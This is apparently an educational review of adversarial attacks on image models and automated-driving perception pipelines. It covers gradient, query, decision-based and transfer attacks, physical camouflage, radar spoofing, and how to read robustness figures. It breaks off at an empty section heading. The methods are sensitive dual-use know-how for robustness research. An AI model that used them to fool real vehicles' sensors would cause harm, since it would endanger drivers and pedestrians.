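# White-box and black-box attacks on sensors and perception pipelines, and what transfer results show about robustness

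## Adversarial attacks, threat models and perception pipelines

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to its input that makes its output wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign may label it a speed limit sign after someone slightly alters every pixel. A few black and white stickers on the sign itself can have a similar effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently showed how to compute such changes for neural networks.

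Automated driving is a natural place to study these attacks because anyone can put up a sign or park a van where a car's sensors will detect it, and an error can cause a collision. Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the car and which part of it they target, so a result from one situation may not hold in another.

### Adversarial examples and what a gradient gives an attacker

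Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition. Take a model f, a natural input x with true label y, and a measure D of the distance between two inputs. An input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers often use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 lets each value move by about 8 of its 256 possible levels. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't affect the true label, so a stop sign with slightly altered pixels is still a stop sign. Many papers also require that the model was correct on the original input x. Stickers and printed patches fit the formula less well because they can change pixels completely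 within a small area, so the attacker is limited by the patch's size and position instead.

To find x′, an attacker can turn the training procedure around. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's output is, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, is a list with one number for each pixel value, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. For a small change δ,

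L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + δ · ∇ₓL(f(x), y).

The last term multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds the results. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, about 150,000 values, and every gradient entry is 0.001 in size. If the attacker uses the gradient to move each value by 0.031 in the direction that raises the loss, the loss grows by about 4.7. With the most common loss function, that would cut the probability the model gives to the right label from 95% to below 1%. Random noise of the same size would make some terms positive and others negative, so they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a sum of around 0.01.

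The approximation holds only close to x, so strong attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. An attacker who cannot compute the gradient may still find a useful direction by sending inputs to the model and observing its outputs.

### Four questions about the attacker

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless it specifies the attack. This is the purpose of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities into changing inputs and observing outputs, which gives the threat model four parts. Vassilev and colleagues likewise list control over test data and query access as separate capabilities.

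An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, sorts attackers' goals by their consequences. The car may mislabel an object, miss one, detect one that does not exist, or misread the lane markings. An attacker may also care only about what the car ends up doing, such as braking for no reason.

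*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives in front of a car that relies mainly on its camera. He tries to hijack that car by changing what appears on a large screen on the back of his own vehicle. In the white-box version, he knows the weights of the driving model, which the paper assumes he can get from the car's make and model. In the black-box version, he has no access to that model and relies on patterns that transfer from another one. He cannot read the car's live outputs or planned route in either version, even when he knows the weights.

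The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe the attacker's knowledge, which is the second question, although definitions of black-box usually also involve the fourth. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send it queries and read its predictions. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights.

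By that standard, someone who has the complete weights but has never seen the training data is a grey-box attacker. Papers on attacks tend to define the terms differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers when it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. Gradients depend on the architecture, weights and defence, not on the training data, so this narrower definition is more useful for comparing attacks.

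"Black-box" is the loosest of the three terms. It covers both an attacker who sends a model thousands of queries and reads a confidence score each time, and one who gets a single attempt at attacking a car he has never touched. A black-box result is hard to interpret unless the paper states which situation applied. A white-box attacker has every option a black-box attacker has, because he can always ignore his extra knowledge.

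### From the sensor to the brakes

Most published attacks on automated driving are designed for modular systems, in which each stage passes its result to the next. Such a system might, for example, control a car behind a van that starts to brake.

The sensors produce raw measurements. A camera records a flat image. A lidar emits laser pulses and times their return to produce a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. A radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure the distance, speed and direction of the objects that reflected them. Satellite positioning and motion sensors measure the car's own position and movement.

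Preprocessing puts these measurements into the form that later stages need, for example by resizing images or converting radar echoes into distances and speeds. Detection then finds objects in the measurements. A camera detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and a lidar detector outputs boxes in three dimensions. At this point the pipeline represents the van as a box labeled "vehicle" with a score of, say, 0.94.

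Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors into one list of objects. Khan and colleagues distinguish late fusion from early fusion. Late fusion detects objects in the camera and lidar data separately, then projects each lidar box into the camera image and accepts a match if it overlaps a camera box by more than a set threshold. Early fusion combines the data first and runs a single detector on the result.

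Tracking links detections from one frame to the next. It gives the van an identity, a position and a speed, and can keep following the van through a few frames in which the detector missed it. The prediction stage uses these tracks to compute where each road user will probably be over the next few seconds. Planning takes the predicted paths, the car's own position and the route, and outputs a trajectory, such as staying in the lane and slowing down. Control converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes.

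Each stage of the pipeline relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error can reach the last stage. The attack in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) exploits this by putting a fixed camouflage pattern on a vehicle so that the detector misplaces the vehicle's box. The later stages process the false positions as usual and infer that the vehicle is cutting in, so the victim's car brakes. But later stages can also remove an error. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that an object missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera's, and that tracking tolerates an occasional missed detection. In other cases, later stages make the error worse. A phantom vehicle at medium distance may have no effect until the prediction stage projects its path into the car's own, causing hard braking.

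Some driving systems replace these stages with an end-to-end model, a single neural network that maps sensor data to driving commands. *AD²* (2026) describes an attack on such a system as a change to a sequence of sensor inputs x₀, …, x_T that produces an unsafe sequence of control outputs y₀, …, y_T. This design helps a white-box attacker, who can compute a gradient from the driving command directly back to the camera image. *UniAda* (2026) does this with an objective that pushes the model's output in a chosen direction.

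### Knowledge and target are independent

How much an attacker knows is separate from which part of the system he targets, and he can know more about one part than another. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) designed a T-shirt pattern, disguised as a red camellia, that makes a simulated car register a stop sign. They optimised the pattern on YOLOv5, a widely used public object detector, as a surrogate for the car's own network, so the attack is black-box towards the model. They class it as grey-box towards the system because they matched their training images to the camera settings of the benchmark behind the driving software.

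For a sensor, the knowledge that matters is physical. A radar has no weights to steal, but it has a waveform, and an attacker who knows its timing and shape can imitate an echo. With that reading of "white-box", examples exist for every combination of knowledge and target:

| | Sensor | Component | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The attacker knows the radar's waveform parameters and transmits a matching signal that creates a phantom object (Zhang and colleagues). | The attacker has the detector's weights and optimises a vehicle's camouflage against them (*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*). | The attacker has the weights of an end-to-end driving model and computes an image change that shifts its driving output (*UniAda*). |
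| Black-box | The attacker observes the radar's transmissions, estimates the parameters and predicts the next signal (Zhang and colleagues). | The attacker optimises the camouflage on a surrogate detector and uses it against an unknown one (*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*). | The attacker uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips into the camera image and disrupt an unknown driving model (*AD²*). |

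An attack's entry point can also differ from its target. In the last cell, the interference enters at the camera, but the attacker wants the car to drive badly.

Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar mostly assume white-box knowledge. They attribute this to visual manipulation being more practical. This makes published camera and lidar results harder to compare, because a difference between them may come from the sensor or from what the attackers knew.

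### What the measured numbers mean

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. That goal may be a wrong output from one module, such as a missed detection in one frame (component level), or wrong behaviour by the whole car (system level). A success rate means little unless its level is stated, because rates at the two levels can differ widely. In experiments by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, a pattern worn by one pedestrian pushed the detector towards reporting stop signs, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs.

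Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, but only 45 under an untargeted attack, its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack's success rate is 50%, because it caused the model to misclassify 45 of the 90 images it had originally classified correctly.

A defender wants to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which no permitted change causes an error. For each such input x with label y, f(x′) = y must hold for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Nobody can check every x′ for a realistic network, and an attack tries only some of them. Any error it finds shows that the input is not robust, but it may miss errors among the changes it did not try. The share of inputs for which an attack finds no error is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

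Using several attacks gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator counts an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, with only 10 in common. Together they break 70, so robust accuracy is at most 30%, compared with a bound of 60% from either attack alone.

Random testing is a poor substitute for this kind of search because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for on purpose. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

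One successful attack within the stated threat model refutes a claim of robustness, but failed attacks cannot prove it, however many there are. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. New attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially, within the threat model stated for each defence. Those seven had relied on gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the accuracy of one defence fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031. A model trained on adversarial examples kept 47% at the same budget, but this is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower the figure unless a proof rules that out.

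Some models have a proven lower bound on their robust accuracy. But, as Carlini and colleagues note, such a proof usually covers only a specific set of examples and a specific distance, and it gives no guarantee for the next image the camera takes.

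## Attacks that use gradients and attacks that only query the model

The better an attack searches, the more tightly it bounds a model's worst-case accuracy. How well it searches depends largely on what parts of the model the attacker can access, and an attacker without the weights usually needs far more attempts.

### Choosing a loss and taking a single step

A white-box attacker starts by choosing a loss to raise. For an image classifier, he can use the loss that most classifiers train on, cross-entropy. This is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label. It is 0.05 when p is 95% and 4.6 when p is 1%. His problem is then to

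maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A high cross-entropy usually goes with a wrong answer, but not always. A model that gives the right label 30% and spreads the rest evenly over ten other labels is still correct. Many attacks therefore use a margin instead, computed from the logits, which are the raw scores a model produces before it converts them to probabilities. If z_k(x′) is the logit for class k, the margin is

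m(x′) = z_y(x′) − max z_k(x′), with the maximum taken over all k ≠ y.

If a model gives the correct label, "stop sign", a logit of 6.1 and the next highest label, "speed limit", a logit of 4.0, the margin is 2.1. The attacker tries to push the margin below zero, where the model gets the label wrong. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the margin because logits respond more linearly to input changes than probabilities do and are therefore easier to optimise.

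The same method works on models that aren't classifiers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the camera model of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They changed pixels on the car ahead to distort the model's estimate of the distance to that car.

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step:

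x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε. The ℓ∞ distance limits each pixel's change separately, so moving one pixel less doesn't allow another to move more. The linear approximation of the loss is therefore largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry, however small that entry is.

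The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes little computation because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, returns every entry of the gradient in one pass. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the method, reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The paper's explanation was that neural networks are close to linear, so a gradient computed at x stays accurate some distance away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on piecewise linear networks, which act as a single linear function within each of many small regions. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the network was significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. A single step can therefore miss errors within the budget.

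### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form used by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For the ℓ∞ distance, Π clips each pixel value separately. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if its gradient entry stays positive. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection brings it back to 108. If the entry then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves back to 106. A second clip keeps all values between 0 and 255. FGSM is the special case with one step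 of size ε. The method is called "descent" because it decreases the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself.

The attacker also chooses the number of steps and the starting point. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a step size of ε/10, so a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of its allowed range in ten steps, and from one edge to the other in twenty.

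The starting point matters because the loss can have many local peaks, and an attack that always starts at x may keep climbing the same one. Attackers therefore often run the attack from several random points within the budget, and only one run has to fool the model. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time.

Gonçalves and colleagues ran these attacks on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.0%. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM cut this to 57.0%, PGD with 20 steps to 49.1% and PGD with 100 steps to 47.5%. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, which suggests that running this attack for longer would add little, though a different loss or starting point might still produce more errors.

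### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker without the weights can't run backpropagation. If the model returns a score for each class, however, he can compute the loss from those scores and measure how it responds to changes in the input. The most direct way is finite differences. He raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the results:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(f(x + h·eᵢ), y) − L(f(x − h·eᵢ), y)] / 2h,

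where eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. This takes two queries per pixel value. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a 20-step attack takes 122,880. An attacker with the weights needs only 20 backward passes.

If the target were a car with a camera running at 10 frames per second, and each frame counted as one query, one gradient would take 614 seconds, or just over ten minutes. The 20-step attack would take almost three and a half hours. For a 224×224 colour image, a single gradient would take more than eight hours.

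Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) avoids going through the pixels one by one. It changes all of them at once, using a random image v whose entries are each +1 or −1:

ĝ = v · [L(f(x + hv), y) − L(f(x − hv), y)] / 2h.

This takes two queries regardless of the size of the image. For small h, the fraction is approximately the sum of all the gradient entries, each multiplied by its random sign. Because vᵢ × vᵢ = 1, multiplying the fraction by vᵢ gives the correct entry for pixel i plus a term vᵢvⱼ·∂L/∂xⱼ for every other pixel j. These extra terms make a single estimate mostly noise, but their signs are random, so they average out to zero over many random choices of v, and the average estimate approaches the true gradient. The attacker then takes a step and projects, as in PGD. Natural evolution strategies (NES) works in much the same way, but usually draws v from a normal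 distribution.

SPSA needs fewer model evaluations than finite differences because it only has to find a direction that raises the loss on the whole, not every entry of the gradient. Uesato and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 model from 94.5% to below 5% with 2,048 model evaluations, a third of what finite differences need for a single gradient.

Larger images take more samples to attack. On a ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, Uesato and colleagues gave each attack a perturbation budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. With 256 samples per step, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29% and NES to 30%. ZOO, which estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, only reduced it to 72%, but Uesato and colleagues ran it without the shortcuts its developers had used for large images. With 8,192 samples per step, SPSA and NES both reduced accuracy to 0%, and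 ZOO reduced it to 10%.

### Searching without a gradient

Another approach is to skip gradient estimation and simply keep changes that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do this with random search. The attack needs class scores because, as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) sets out, it tries to lower the margin between the right class and its closest rival. At each step, the attacker

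1. picks a square at a random position in the image,
2. pushes the pixel values inside it up or down to the limit of the budget,
3. queries the model with the result, and
4. keeps the change if the margin fell, or discards it if not.

The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, so the first ones make coarse changes and later ones refine them. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the attack uses the maximum perturbation at every step. This makes sense for the same reason that FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. If the loss is roughly linear, the most damaging changes are the largest ones the budget allows, and trying smaller ones mostly wastes queries.

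Square changes work well against image models because convolutional networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. A block of equal changes can affect a filter strongly, whereas independent changes to single pixels partly cancel out. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the previous best attack of this kind under the ℓ∞ distance, when any wrong label counted as success.

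The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), one of the methods Chen and colleagues tested, works in a similar way. It picks a direction, such as a single pixel or a wave pattern across the image, tries a small step forward or backward along it, and keeps the step if it lowers the probability the model gives the right class. The total change stays small because the directions are at right angles to one another. After T steps of size s, its Euclidean length is at most s√T, so 1,000 steps of 0.1 give a length of at most 3.2.

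### When the attacker sees only the decision

Some systems return only their final answer. A small change to the input then usually leaves the output the same, so the attacker has no difference to measure. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as a photograph of a different object, and gradually making it more like the original.

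A boundary separates the images the model labels correctly from those it doesn't. The attacker starts with a mislabeled image far from x. He makes a random sideways move that keeps his distance from x about the same, then a small move towards x, and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, he keeps the new image, and if it is right, he goes back to the previous one. By repeating this, he moves along the boundary and gets closer to x.

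The model's answers also help the attacker choose a step size. Where the decision boundary is nearly flat, about half of all short sideways steps from it will leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are probably too long.

In a decision-based attack, the attacker starts with a misclassified image and succeeds once its distance from x is within the budget ε. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports final perturbations about as small as those from gradient-based attacks on standard image tasks. The attack needs many queries because each answer shows only which side of the decision boundary the image is on. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that a good result may take hundreds of thousands of updates.

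Later methods need fewer queries. *Triangle Attack* (2021) questions whether an attack needs to stay on the decision boundary. Returning to the boundary takes a binary search, in which the attacker repeatedly tests the midpoint between a correctly labelled image and a misclassified one, using one query each time. When the researchers added this search to their attack, the success rate fell steadily as the search used more queries. An attacker who sees only labels can also avoid most queries by building the attack on a surrogate model, one of the options that *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) lists.

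| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost on a 32×32 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | The architecture, weights and defence | One backward pass per step |
| Finite differences | A score for each class | 6,144 queries per step |
| SPSA | A score for each class | Two queries per random direction, with many directions per step |
| Square Attack | A score for each class | One query per square |
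| Boundary Attack | The final label | One query per proposed image |

### Why a car on the road is hard to query

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* names autonomous cars among the closed systems whose risks such attacks could expose. A car in traffic is still hard to attack this way, even with the more efficient methods. At 10 frames per second, the 2,048 evaluations that SPSA needed on small images would take almost three and a half minutes. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects a stop sign 70 metres away has it in view for about five seconds, or 50 frames.

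Querying a car is also difficult because it doesn't show its class scores to people outside, who can see only whether it brakes or turns. This response comes after tracking, planning and control, so it may be delayed or depend on several frames. The attacker might not know which change caused it.

Finite differences and SPSA also compare the model's outputs for two almost identical inputs. Between one camera frame and the next, the car moves, the light changes and the sensor adds noise, and these differences can easily affect the output more than a small test change does. Averaging over more queries would help, but the attacker has few queries to use. The attacker also has to change the scene for each query, which a screen could do, but a printed sign would need reprinting every time.

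Most of these obstacles disappear if the attacker can get the car's camera module or driving computer. He can feed it recorded images on a workbench and repeat each one exactly. At 1,000 queries per second, the 122,880 queries of the finite-difference attack would take about two minutes. He could prepare the attack there and take only the finished pattern to the road, where it would still have to work from different distances and in different light. So anyone who claims that a car resists query attacks needs to specify whether the attacker had access only to a moving car or could test the same hardware beforehand.

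### What a white-box attacker can always do

A white-box attacker has every option that a black-box attacker has, and this can be stated precisely. Fix the goal, the budget ε and the set of test inputs. Let B be the set of attacks available to the black-box attacker, W the set available to the white-box attacker, and R(a) the robust accuracy under attack a. A query returns f(x′), and someone who has the model can compute f(x′) himself. Every attack in B is therefore also in W, so

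min R(a) over all a in W ≤ min R(a) over all a in B.

The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack.

This assumes that the white-box attacker has the whole system, including any preprocessing and defence, can run it at least as often as the black-box attacker can query it, and can make the same observations. The white-box attacker in *Beyond Crash* can't read the car's live outputs, so a black-box attacker who could read them would have information that the white-box attacker lacks. Similarly, if a defence draws random numbers once and then keeps them, queries to the running system may reveal something about those numbers that the weights don't.

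The two sides of the inequality can also be equal, because a black-box attacker with unlimited queries could try every permitted image. If each value in a 32×32 colour image can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, it can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. An attacker with the weights can find errors without such a search.

The inequality compares the best attack in each set, so it doesn't imply that PGD is stronger than Square Attack, or that the white-box attack in a particular paper is stronger than the black-box one. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack can outperform gradient-based attacks on standard benchmarks, which can be a sign of gradient masking.

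White-box attacks can also differ greatly in strength. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that scores each part of a video for unusual events and uses the highest score for the whole video. They measured performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. When PGD targeted the score for the whole video, AUROC on the abnormal test videos from three datasets stayed between 45% and 51%. When it targeted the individual frames with the same budget of 2/255, AUROC fell below 1% on all three. The gradient of a maximum passes only through the highest-scoring part of the video, so the first attack left most frames almost unchanged.

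Chen and colleagues tested driving models with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For cars within 20 metres, it made OpenPilot's model overestimate the distance by 34 metres on average, compared with 18 metres under FGSM and 0.3 metres under random noise. But Auto-PGD was the weakest of the three against a stop-sign detector, which still found 89% of the signs, compared with 61% under FGSM and 63% under random noise. The noise was Gaussian, which has no fixed limit, so the budgets may not have been equal. Even so, testing the detector only with Auto-PGD would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

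### Both kinds of attack on the same model

Gonçalves and colleagues used AutoAttack, a widely used set of three gradient-based attacks and Square Attack, which only queries the model. They set a perturbation budget of 8/255 and counted an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeded. Square Attack was the weakest of the four on their ResNet-18. They expected this, because they treat a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones as a possible sign of unreliable gradients.

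Their results also show how much the choice of white-box attack matters. The paper proposes a module that rescales signals inside the network. Adding it raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under PGD with 20 steps, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain disappeared under the stronger test. Against the model with the module, 30 steps of an attack on the margin reduced accuracy to 52.3%, while 100 steps of ordinary PGD reduced it only to 57.0%.

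In *FrameShield*, Nafez and colleagues compared PGD with two query attacks on a video model trained to resist attack. NES and Bandit both estimate gradients from the model's scores. The figures are AUROC over all test videos:

| Attack | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 77.2% | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| NES | 84.2% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Bandit | 83.5% | 79.3% | 77.9% |

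PGD was the strongest of the three attacks on every dataset. The gap was widest on TAD, a collection of traffic videos, where PGD lowered AUROC by 7.9 points and Bandit lowered it by 1.6. On the abnormal TAD videos alone, PGD lowered AUROC from 50.9% to 30.0%, while the query attacks lowered it to about 44%.

The PGD budget was 0.5/255, half of one brightness level, which an ordinary 8-bit image can't store. The comparison doesn't repeat the budget for NES and Bandit or give their query counts, so their weaker results could come from stopping early as well as from having less information. AutoAttack was stronger than PGD on this model. On UCF-Crime, it lowered AUROC to 72.1%, 6.6 points below the result under PGD, which was only 0.6 points below the result under Bandit.

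An older experiment by Uesato and colleagues compared the attacks image by image. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA at a budget of 8/255, although SPSA could use 8,192 samples at each of up to 100 steps. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images, or about 2 of the 1,000 they tested. Counting those images as successful attacks too lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy from 47% to 46.8%.

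## Attacks built on one model and used on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for an adversarial input on a surrogate, a model they control, and presents only the finished input to the target. The attacks described so far search on the target itself, using either its gradients or its outputs. A transfer attack suits someone who wants to fool passing cars, because they can prepare a sign without access to any of those cars.

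### How a transfer attack works

The attacker

1. downloads a public model that does the same job as the target, or trains one himself,
2. attacks this surrogate using its gradients, for example with PGD, and
3. uses the result on the target, either by sending it the altered image or by putting a printed pattern where its camera will record it.

The attacker maximises the surrogate's loss L(S(x′), y) within the perturbation budget, where x′ is the altered input and y the correct output, and hopes that the target T also gets x′ wrong, so that T(x′) ≠ y. The maximisation doesn't involve T, so the attacker can take as many steps as he likes without anyone noticing. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks which query the target heavily use a lot of resources and easily raise alarms.

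The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built on the surrogate model that also fool the target, but researchers differ on what counts as fooling it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, count every input whose label changes on the target. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, also require the target to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. The rate also depends on which examples researchers try on the target. Suppose an attack fools the surrogate on 80 of 100 images, and 60 of those 80 also fool the target. The transfer rate is 75% if researchers count only those 80, but 60% if they count all 100 and the other 20 fail on the target.

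### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker may have neither a suitable model nor the data to train one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that he can use the target to label his training data, even when he sees only the final label for each image he sends.

He starts with a few images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, and trains a surrogate on the labels that the target returns. He then makes a new image from each old one:

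x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓS_c(x)),

where S_c is the surrogate's output for the class c that the target gave to x, and λ is a step size. The calculation resembles FGSM, but its purpose is to collect useful training data. The surrogate's output changes quickly in these directions, so labels there help it learn where the target's decision boundary lies. The attacker gets labels for the new images, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. The researchers also tried sending random noise, but the surrogate couldn't learn from the labels, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally handles.

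Papernot and colleagues built adversarial examples on a surrogate model and tested them on a neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, which misclassified 84.24% of them. For models hosted by Amazon and Google, they used a much simpler surrogate, logistic regression, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values. They needed 800 queries to each target, and Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's 88.94%.

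The attackers couldn't see inside these models, but the services had trained them for the researchers' accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in this test, which customers train on their own data, from Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data. Copying a general model like Cloud Vision would probably take far more than 800 labels.

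This method uses the 800 queries to train a surrogate model, which the attacker can then use to prepare attacks on any number of images without querying the target again. A query attack such as SPSA has to start again for each new image. The surrogate also lacks any defence the target has, so its gradients stay usable even if that defence has made the target's own gradients useless. Researchers therefore also use transfer attacks to check for gradient masking.

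### Why a change that fools one model can fool another

Suppose the attacker takes one FGSM step on the surrogate, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL_S). For a small step, the target's loss rises by approximately

δ · ∇ₓL_T = ε · Σ sign(∂L_S/∂xᵢ) · ∂L_T/∂xᵢ.

The attack's change to a pixel value raises the target model's loss if the two models' gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if the signs differ. If the target's gradient entries are all the same size and a fraction p of the signs match, the total increase in loss is 2p − 1 times what a white-box attacker would get.

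In the earlier example of an image with about 150,000 values, a white-box step raised the loss by about 4.7. A surrogate that agrees with the target on only 60% of the gradient signs would still raise it by about 0.93, cutting the probability of the right label from 95% to about 37%. The surrogate can therefore be a rough copy of the target, because even slight agreement adds up over so many values.

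Papernot and colleagues attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, and they found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the targets'. The two observations are closely related because the gradient of the margin at a decision boundary is perpendicular to that boundary. Two models whose boundaries run in the same direction near x therefore also have aligned gradients there.

Experiments on handwritten digits support this account. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images, then tested adversarial examples built on each model against the other four. More than 94% transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. Logistic regression has only straight boundaries between classes, so models trained on different samples probably end up with similar ones. For these models, the attack could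 change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, almost ten times the 8/255 common in later work, and a larger change can make up for weaker alignment.

Examples also transferred between different types of model. A decision tree, which classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the examples built on logistic regression. Neural networks were harder to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the model used to build the examples. A majority vote of five types of model still misclassified 44.14% of the logistic regression examples. Differences between source models are harder to interpret, because the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes to the images than the other attacks did.

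Models trained separately might have similar decision boundaries because they learn the same features. A feature is a pattern that helps predict the label, such as a sign's red border or a fine texture that tends to appear with the sign. If several models rely on the same texture, changing it can fool all of them, even if a person wouldn't notice the change.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the Transformer, a network design that many recent driving models share. Their attack distorts the Transformer's internal features, especially those for the road, without using the driving output. The main attack is grey-box because it assumes access to the gradients of the target's own Transformer, but they report that its examples also transfer to other models. They add that transfer attacks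 generally weaken when the surrogate and target have learned different driving policies.

These accounts are plausible, but the question is still open. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even why adversarial perturbations work has no widely accepted explanation.

### What raises the transfer rate

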